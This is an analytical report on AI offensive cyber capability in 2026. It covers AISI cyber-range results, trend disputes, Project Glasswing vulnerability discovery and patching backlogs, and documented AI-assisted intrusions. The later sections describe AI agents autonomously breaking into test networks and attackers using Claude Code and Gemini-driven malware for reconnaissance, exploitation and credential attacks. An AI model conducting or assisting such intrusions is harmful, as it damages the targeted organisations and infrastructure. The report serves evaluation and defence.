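In both ranges the model works alone, running a command, reading the result and then deciding what to try next. It uses the standard hacking tools in Kali, a version of Linux. AISI lets each attempt run to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or tens of millions of words. An attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

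### What Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower.

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, a week after the House briefings. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and also failed Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On the expert capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a tie given AISI's margins of 8.0 and 8.7 points, respectively. AISI had originally put Mythos Preview at 73 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent, which is the nearest independent figure for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

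AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The post also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, up from 2, but doesn't explain the change.

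Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, statisticians would usually treat any true rate from about 7 to 65 percent as compatible with that result. The true rate here is the one AISI would find if it ran the test thousands of times. At a true rate of 7 percent, about one batch of ten attempts in 40 would produce three or more successes. At 65 percent, three or fewer successes would be about equally rare. The table shows the same calculation for each result.

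| Model | Range | Attempts finished | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

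These intervals overlap too much for the scores to rank the models. Even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt, two batches of ten would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger, including its success on Cooling Tower, makes luck less likely, but the results on The Last Ones alone can't rule it out.

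A single success shows that a model can do the task, and one success may be enough for an attacker. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. At a 7 percent success rate, the chance is about 30 percent. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the victim and make the next attempt harder.

The Cooling Tower result fills a gap in Anthropic's April results, which included no successful attack on industrial equipment. AISI had warned against drawing strong conclusions from the first failure, because Mythos Preview had got stuck on the office computers, so the attempt did not properly test its skill on the industrial part. The newer checkpoint got through both the office and industrial parts. This is the most direct public evidence that the model could threaten a poorly defended utility, although a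 seven-step simulation leaves out much of what protects a real plant.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also uses its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then looked at how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and found the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

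If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, it follows the formula

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

where h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the number of months it takes to double. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. Starting from 16 minutes, a year would bring one and a half doublings and a horizon of about 45 minutes. In February 2026 AISI lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. A year at that pace brings just over two and a half doublings, so the horizon grows to about 94 minutes. The gap widens quickly. After two years the slower pace gives a little over two hours and the faster one about nine.

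Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI couldn't say by how much, because the test had too few tasks hard enough to show the models' limits. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

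That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of what AISI allows in its ranges. AISI kept it low to compare new models with old ones. At that limit, the results understate what a determined attacker could get out of a recent model, because newer models gain the most from extra tokens. The results may also overstate what models can do, because AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks, and a different set of long tasks might have proved harder.

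The earlier trend looks fairly solid. When AISI recalculated it, leaving out a different model each time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that makes similar estimates for programming tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. But AISI would not say whether the two new models were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

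### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

On 4 June, Chris Meserole told the House committee's cybersecurity subcommittee that the newest models' hacking abilities "follow a longstanding trendline" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He accepted that the threat was real but argued that nobody should have been surprised.

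Meserole offered two kinds of evidence. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix problems in real software. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the top score would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Mythos Preview then scored 93 percent. The second was a series of vulnerabilities that AI systems had found on their own. In 2024, a system in a US government competition found one in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20.

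A week later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a different conclusion in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Such an index estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that at the usual pace models would have taken another 7 months to reach its level. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90 percent confidence interval 1 to 5 months).

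This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the two models nearly tied. Epoch AI explained that AISI had first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing participants received a stronger checkpoint. Many older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, as both scored close to the maximum. The difference appeared only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

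The index is only partly independent of the companies because it uses some scores that they produced. For the smart contract benchmark, Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview 100 percent because Anthropic had said that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. That score may not be comparable with the others, since Anthropic's May test covered 12 contracts and the full benchmark has 405. Epoch AI also had to judge what a perfect score would be. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws would let an attacker run code, so Epoch AI counted success out of about 584 flaws instead of 898. That raises Mythos Preview's result from 17 percent to 27 percent. Epoch AI found that its conclusions held for any assumed maximum of 50 percent or more.

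Meserole and Epoch AI can both be largely right, because Meserole's evidence concerns programming and finding vulnerabilities, while Epoch AI's index mostly measures writing exploits. Epoch AI was unsure how far Mythos Preview had advanced at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own Firefox tests had also shown a much bigger improvement in writing exploits than in finding vulnerabilities.

Steady progress in general skill can also produce a sudden jump on long tasks, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model must get every one right, a model that gets 93 percent of steps right will finish about one attempt in ten, while one that gets 96 percent right will finish more than one in four. This is a simplification, since in a real attack a model can retry a step or find another route.

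SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, can understate a leap because scores can't exceed 100 percent. Mythos Preview scored about 93 percent, up from about 80 percent for the leading models a few months before, which means it failed about a third as many tasks. Meserole's list of earlier discoveries shows that AI systems had been finding real flaws for two years, which corrects some of the coverage. But counts of flaws depend heavily on how long people searched and how much they spent, so the list is weak evidence of whether the underlying ability jumped.

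To settle the matter, researchers would need to run the same unsaturated exploit tests on many models released before and after April. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires models to carry out attacks from beginning to end, offers a partial check. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. On this test, OpenAI took about three months to come close to Mythos Preview. This is consistent with a lead near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, or with a trend that sped up during those months.

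The evidence on exploits favors Epoch AI's view. Its whole interval for the lead is above zero, and AISI, which runs its own tests, counts the two April models among the largest jumps it has seen. The size of the lead is much less certain. A policymaker who had followed the general trend would have expected models like these in 2026, but probably not as early as April.

### Harder targets

All of AISI's spring results came from networks that were easier to attack than most real ones. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no security staff watching for intruders and little of the defensive software that a large company would use. Models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, and they started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI agreed with Anthropic that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't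 say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, a budget of more than 100 million tokens would probably have raised the model's scores.

Later tests have removed some of these limits. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud environment. The search uncovered a previously unnoticed mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The test used a real system rather than a simulation, but AISI's engineers directed the search and the models did not have to avoid detection.

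Irregular has also been testing OpenAI's models on real software and hardware with a benchmark called FrontierCyber. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in that evaluation, and therefore concludes that Sol did not cross a new threshold. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, was a clearer advance.

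| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide for AI models. GPT-6 Astra improved at every level except the top one. It scored about twice as high as Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench.

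AISI published the most important of these later results on 1 December. Its newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has much stronger security controls than earlier ones and, unlike them, no route deliberately left for the attacker to find. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months.

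GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. That is higher than the upper limit for the April version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested, on a network much easier to attack.

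Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI has not published how long the attack takes a human. The five months that some coverage compared with the five hours is how long AISI spent building the test network.

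The models' methods also surprised AISI, which had not seen them in its ranges before. Both Astra models formed theories about where the network might be weak, ran experiments and wrote their own tools when the available ones didn't work. This behavior is relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the top level of the company's risk scale and one above the "High" it gave GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target after receiving only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

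The test still favored the attacker in several ways. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Because of the mistake, the test can't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, which also began inside the network.

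The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This probably both helped and hurt the models, because a small network is easier to search but offers fewer ways in. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The biggest remaining uncertainty is how the models would perform against human defenders. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team to investigate a warning or shut an intruder out. An alert team might have plenty of chances to notice a 15-hour attack, but a small water utility with no one on duty overnight might have none. Despite this uncertainty, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and, as Constantin reported, told organizations to reassess their defenses now.

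AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. It also intends to test models from other companies. Until it does, nobody can compare the Astra models with Anthropic's latest on this range. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, but it has not yet published a result from one.

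## What defenders found when they used the models

AISI designed its networks as targets, but the organizations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in software that people actually use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Repairs have been much slower, and by 2 November maintainers of open-source software had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

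These models clearly helped defenders a lot. It is harder to say how much Mythos Preview in particular contributed, because the partners also searched much harder than before and often used several models at once.

### What the partners reported

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the most useful figures. The earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Of these, 180 were severe enough that they could harm a user who simply visited a malicious web page. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reported that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in all of April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

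The jump from 22 to 271 exaggerates the difference between the models. The Opus 4.6 scan lasted two weeks, while by April Mozilla had built an automated system around Mythos Preview. Some of the April spike would probably have happened without Mythos Preview. The other 152 fixes that month were alone seven times the 2025 monthly average, and March was also unusually busy, with roughly 85 fixes, about a fifth of April's total. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models".

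| Organization | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150 | 22 with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148 |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Fewer false alarms than human testers |
| Palo Alto Networks | Over five times the usual number of patches in one release | A year of penetration testing in under three weeks |
| Amazon Web Services | More ways to strengthen well-tested code, no count | Better than earlier models |

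Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so its results don't show what Mythos Preview did on its own. In the LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with their owners' permission to find weak points) reports looking for a breakdown by model and finding none.

Counting flaws also understates the models' value. Epoch AI noted that at both Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, Mythos Preview showed how several minor flaws could combine into a serious attack. Engineers could then tell which to fix first.

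### Better models or more searching

Epoch AI also used CVE records, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws, to count the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations published. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. CVE records often appear well after a flaw is discovered, so Epoch AI expected the totals to keep rising.

The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but spending on searches rose at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI had its own program, Daybreak. The number of flaws found is roughly

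flaws found = money spent searching × flaws found per dollar

and the CVE counts show only the left-hand side. Suppose a company spent $50,000 a month on searches in 2025 and found 20 serious flaws. In May it spent $200,000 and found 72. Its count rose by 260 percent, yet the cost of each flaw went up from $2,500 to almost $2,800. On a chart this would look like a breakthrough.

The cost per flaw can also understate a model's improvement. Searchers find the easy flaws first, so the cost should rise over time if the tools stay the same. A model that kept it steady in heavily searched code would be an improvement.

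Nobody seems to have published a fair, large-scale comparison of the models. Such a test would give several models the same version of the same programs, with equal budgets and the same supporting software. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written which report would count the real flaws and the false alarms. XBOW, a security company that had access to Mythos Preview, came closest with its benchmark of website flaws. XBOW found the model substantially better than earlier ones at spotting likely vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. But GPT-5.5 cost much less to run, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most purposes, according to the LessWrong essay.

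### The curl scan

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access scanned curl with the model for him.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the report that arrived on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

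Stenberg's team had been using three other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security. Over eight to ten months, those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. This gives some outside support to OpenAI's claim that Codex Security has helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities elsewhere, although Stenberg didn't separate its findings from those of the other two tools. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the three tools and called the hype "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that his results came from one codebase and that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find.

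Both Epoch AI and the LessWrong essay replied that there may have been little left to find, since curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Later findings weaken that reply. The security company Aisle scanned curl after the Mythos Preview scan and found six more vulnerabilities that received CVE records. By Aisle's account, one was the oldest issue ever reported in curl, so it must have been there in May. The project's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

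Stanislav Fort, Aisle's founder and chief scientist, argued in the comments on the LessWrong essay that his company had clearly beaten Mythos Preview on this target. A commenter objected that Aisle had been scanning curl for months. Fort answered that both systems had had one attempt at the code. The second searcher still has an advantage, because everything it finds counts as something the first one missed. Mythos Preview had itself found a flaw that Aisle's earlier scans had missed. A fair comparison would require running both systems on the same code, with neither benefiting from the other's fixes, and reporting what each run cost.

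In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw in curl, which she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. In rare conditions, a malicious server could use this to run its own code on the victim's machine. The curl team rated the flaw high severity, a grade it had given only two others since 2021. The May report had covered the same part of curl and found no memory errors, so either that scan missed the flaw or someone introduced it later.

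Anthropic does not seem to have said which model the scanner uses, so this doesn't vindicate Mythos Preview. The scanner's next report, in November, was less impressive. It listed 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the team confirmed only five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then the team had also adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but used the label "vulnerability" far too readily.

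### Recognizing a flaw and finding one

Fort's own experiments are the other main argument against treating Mythos Preview as a special case. He took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the FreeBSD flaw that lets an attacker take over a server.

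The models' results varied much more on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, which involves numbers wrapping around. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the OpenBSD code "robust".

Fort acknowledged that the models received the relevant function and some background on what it did, rather than whole programs to search. For OpenBSD, the prompt also told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, as the LessWrong essay pointed out, and that hint was most of the answer.

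After publication, a reader suggested testing whether the models could recognize that the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. Fort gave six of them the patched code three times each. They reported a nonexistent vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. The others tended to label this kind of code vulnerable whether or not it had been fixed, which makes their reports less useful.

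In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that caught the flaw but also flagged two-thirds of the safe functions would produce 667 reports, 666 of them false. Most ordinary functions probably look less suspicious than the patched FreeBSD one, so a model would flag a smaller share of them, but someone would still have to check every report.

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tried the harder version of Fort's test. According to the LessWrong essay, it gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, without hints. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the right function. Semgrep's test was still easier than Anthropic's, in which Mythos Preview received the whole program, although Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD.

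Fort replies that a good system can do the narrowing down by breaking a program into pieces, sending each piece to a cheap model and using other checks to throw out the false alarms. Aisle later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way with inexpensive models, though it did not claim to have found the OpenBSD one. It has also found new flaws, including 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year. Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there.

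These discoveries are better evidence than the experiments with isolated code, but they support a narrower claim, that a skilled team can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. Aisle's product combines proprietary models with open-source models that the company has trained further, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), so its record doesn't show that someone could download a small model and get the same results. Aisle also has a commercial reason to argue that the system around the model matters most, because it sells this product.

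The main difference is that Mythos Preview seems to need less human help to narrow the search and discard false alarms. Epoch AI similarly thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

### From discovery to installation

The curl team fixed the serious flaw quickly by the standards of the field. Tong reported it on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours. The team then cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

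A fix in curl protects users only once it reaches the products that contain curl. That summer Stenberg met the IT staff of a very large US power infrastructure company, whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code in a Windows system folder. They asked him to update it, but he couldn't, because another application had put it there and only that application's maker could replace it without a serious risk of breaking something. The company first had to work out which application it was.

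Most of the flaws that Claude models find never get that far. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November shows where they stop.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flags a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report after review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers receive a report without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
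| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |

The first delay is in checking, since outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. The second is in reporting. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. Some are duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many real ones.

Patching is the slowest stage. Between 22 May, the date of the dashboard figures Coopersmith quoted, and 2 November, the number of vulnerabilities reported rose by 3,491 and the number patched rose by 532. Maintainers received more than six new reports for every patch they released.

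The low number of patches made some people suspicious. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a vulnerability's details become public, some were patching without announcing it, and many were overloaded.

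The first explanation no longer holds, because the 90 days for everything reported by 22 May ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches in November were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about 40 percent of them after more than five months. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports may explain part of the gap, and overload probably explains much of the rest.

Stenberg's posts describe this overload at curl. AI-written reports used to be mostly nonsense, but since the spring they have usually been accurate, which makes them harder to dismiss. The maintainers were so worn out that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

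Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to the May update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April launch announcement, promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. The credits can pay for some work on fixes as well as searches, but the donations are much smaller, even though human time is the bottleneck.

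Companies that own their code can fix it much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This difference also makes it misleading to compare OpenAI's 3,000 fixes with the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, since OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whose software its tool helped to fix.

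### Water systems and local governments

A water utility or a county government buys most of its software. It usually can't read the source code, and it couldn't safely fix a flaw if it found one. Its security depends on suppliers releasing patches and on someone installing them.

The organizations Anthropic named at the launch of Glasswing included Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, but no water utility or local government. Utilities and local governments often use those companies' products, so they benefit mostly through updates. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep growing. This means more work for a utility where one person looks after the computers, at a time when Mythos Preview can turn some patches into exploits within hours.

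The power company had IT staff and a vulnerability scanner but still couldn't fix its copy of curl. A small utility may not know it has curl. Scanners also depend on public data that is getting worse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. The database now adds details only to the highest-risk entries, so automated tools have less information for ranking the rest.

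Some defenses don't depend on any particular patch. In its May update, Anthropic recommended safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs. A utility can do these things without an advanced model, though it still needs someone with time to do them. Small organizations have reason to take these steps, as at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios.

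If local water utilities get advanced tools, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued they would, the tools may be most useful for looking for mistakes in how systems are set up, as AISI's models did on its research platform. Utilities control their own settings, so they could fix these mistakes without waiting for a supplier. But AISI had engineers to direct the search. Anthropic's expanded access program, which opened on 6 October, is for "qualifying security professionals", and many small utilities don't employ any.

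## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 show that spies and criminals already use AI at most stages of a break-in, and describe a few attacks on previously undocumented flaws. The AI companies' own agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also broken into real organizations during security tests. Anthropic has found no hackers using Mythos Preview, and the attacks it has described involved its less capable models.

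Reports like these can prove that a kind of attack is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because somebody has to notice the attack, work out that AI was involved and decide to publish. An AI company can see only how people use its own models, and it can't see an attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer. Victims can see the intrusion but usually can't tell whether AI wrote the code.

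A company may publish more cases because its monitoring improved, even if the number of operations fell. For example, if it published four cases in a year when it caught one operation in 50, and twelve the next year when it caught one in 10, the true number fell from 200 to 120. Companies also pick their most striking cases to publish. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the cases it described "aren't typical misuse".

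### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organizations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

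Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points. Claude mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing and using an exploit, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

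Anthropic estimated, without specifying what the percentage measured, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Logan Graham repeated the estimate to Congress. Claude's share of the time in that sequence would be anywhere from 86 to 99 percent, but its share would be much lower if the work were weighted by importance, since people made every decision to attack. The figure mainly shows that a few operators could run many intrusions at once.

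Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most of the group's tools were standard open-source programs that professional security testers use, and the code it wrote itself mainly connected them to Claude. The group used existing techniques with a new degree of automation. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks, but this case doesn't show that, because Anthropic described these attackers as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

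Outsiders can check little of the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other defenders search their own records for the group. Several security researchers objected at the time. Anthropic also gave no public evidence for the link to the Chinese state. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists the campaign but describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include technical traces for several cases.

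### What Google has seen

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI, based on misuse of Google's Gemini model and on break-ins that the company's consultants investigate. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware in active use that relied on AI to change its behavior while running. The February 2026 edition reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

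The May 2026 edition described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many organizations at once. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing servers. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

This flaw was a logic error, like the one in the water utility's billing site. Anthropic had given no details of the logic errors that Mythos Preview found, so Google's case is useful independent evidence that AI can help exploit such errors.

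Google had high confidence that a model had helped both find and exploit the flaw. Its published evidence was the style of the code, which had a textbook layout, long explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. That style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the script.

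State-linked groups were also using AI to study vulnerabilities. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them, a task Google thought would be impractical by hand. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. Google did not say whether either effort led to a break-in.

In a newer approach, the Android malware PROMPTSPY sent Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen, and Gemini sent back instructions on where to tap. The attacker did not have to plan every step in advance. But malware like this depends on a company that can cut off its access, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY.

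On 16 November Google published another edition, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that attackers had used an AI system that by itself turned flaws into working attacks on real targets. State-backed groups and criminals were also using teams of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. This is a clear advance on May, when Google could point only to an exploit that criminals may never have used. The attacks don't show that attackers have a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because a weaker model can also succeed if it tries enough flaws on enough targets.

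### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Mythos-class models or the related Fable line, which was illicit distillation.

Several cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one, a thief used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Thieves have used stolen credentials for decades, but these thieves also had AI to help them find valuable data in systems they often didn't understand.

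The intruders at an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic didn't say whether this was true. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the infrastructure attacks that concerned the House committee.

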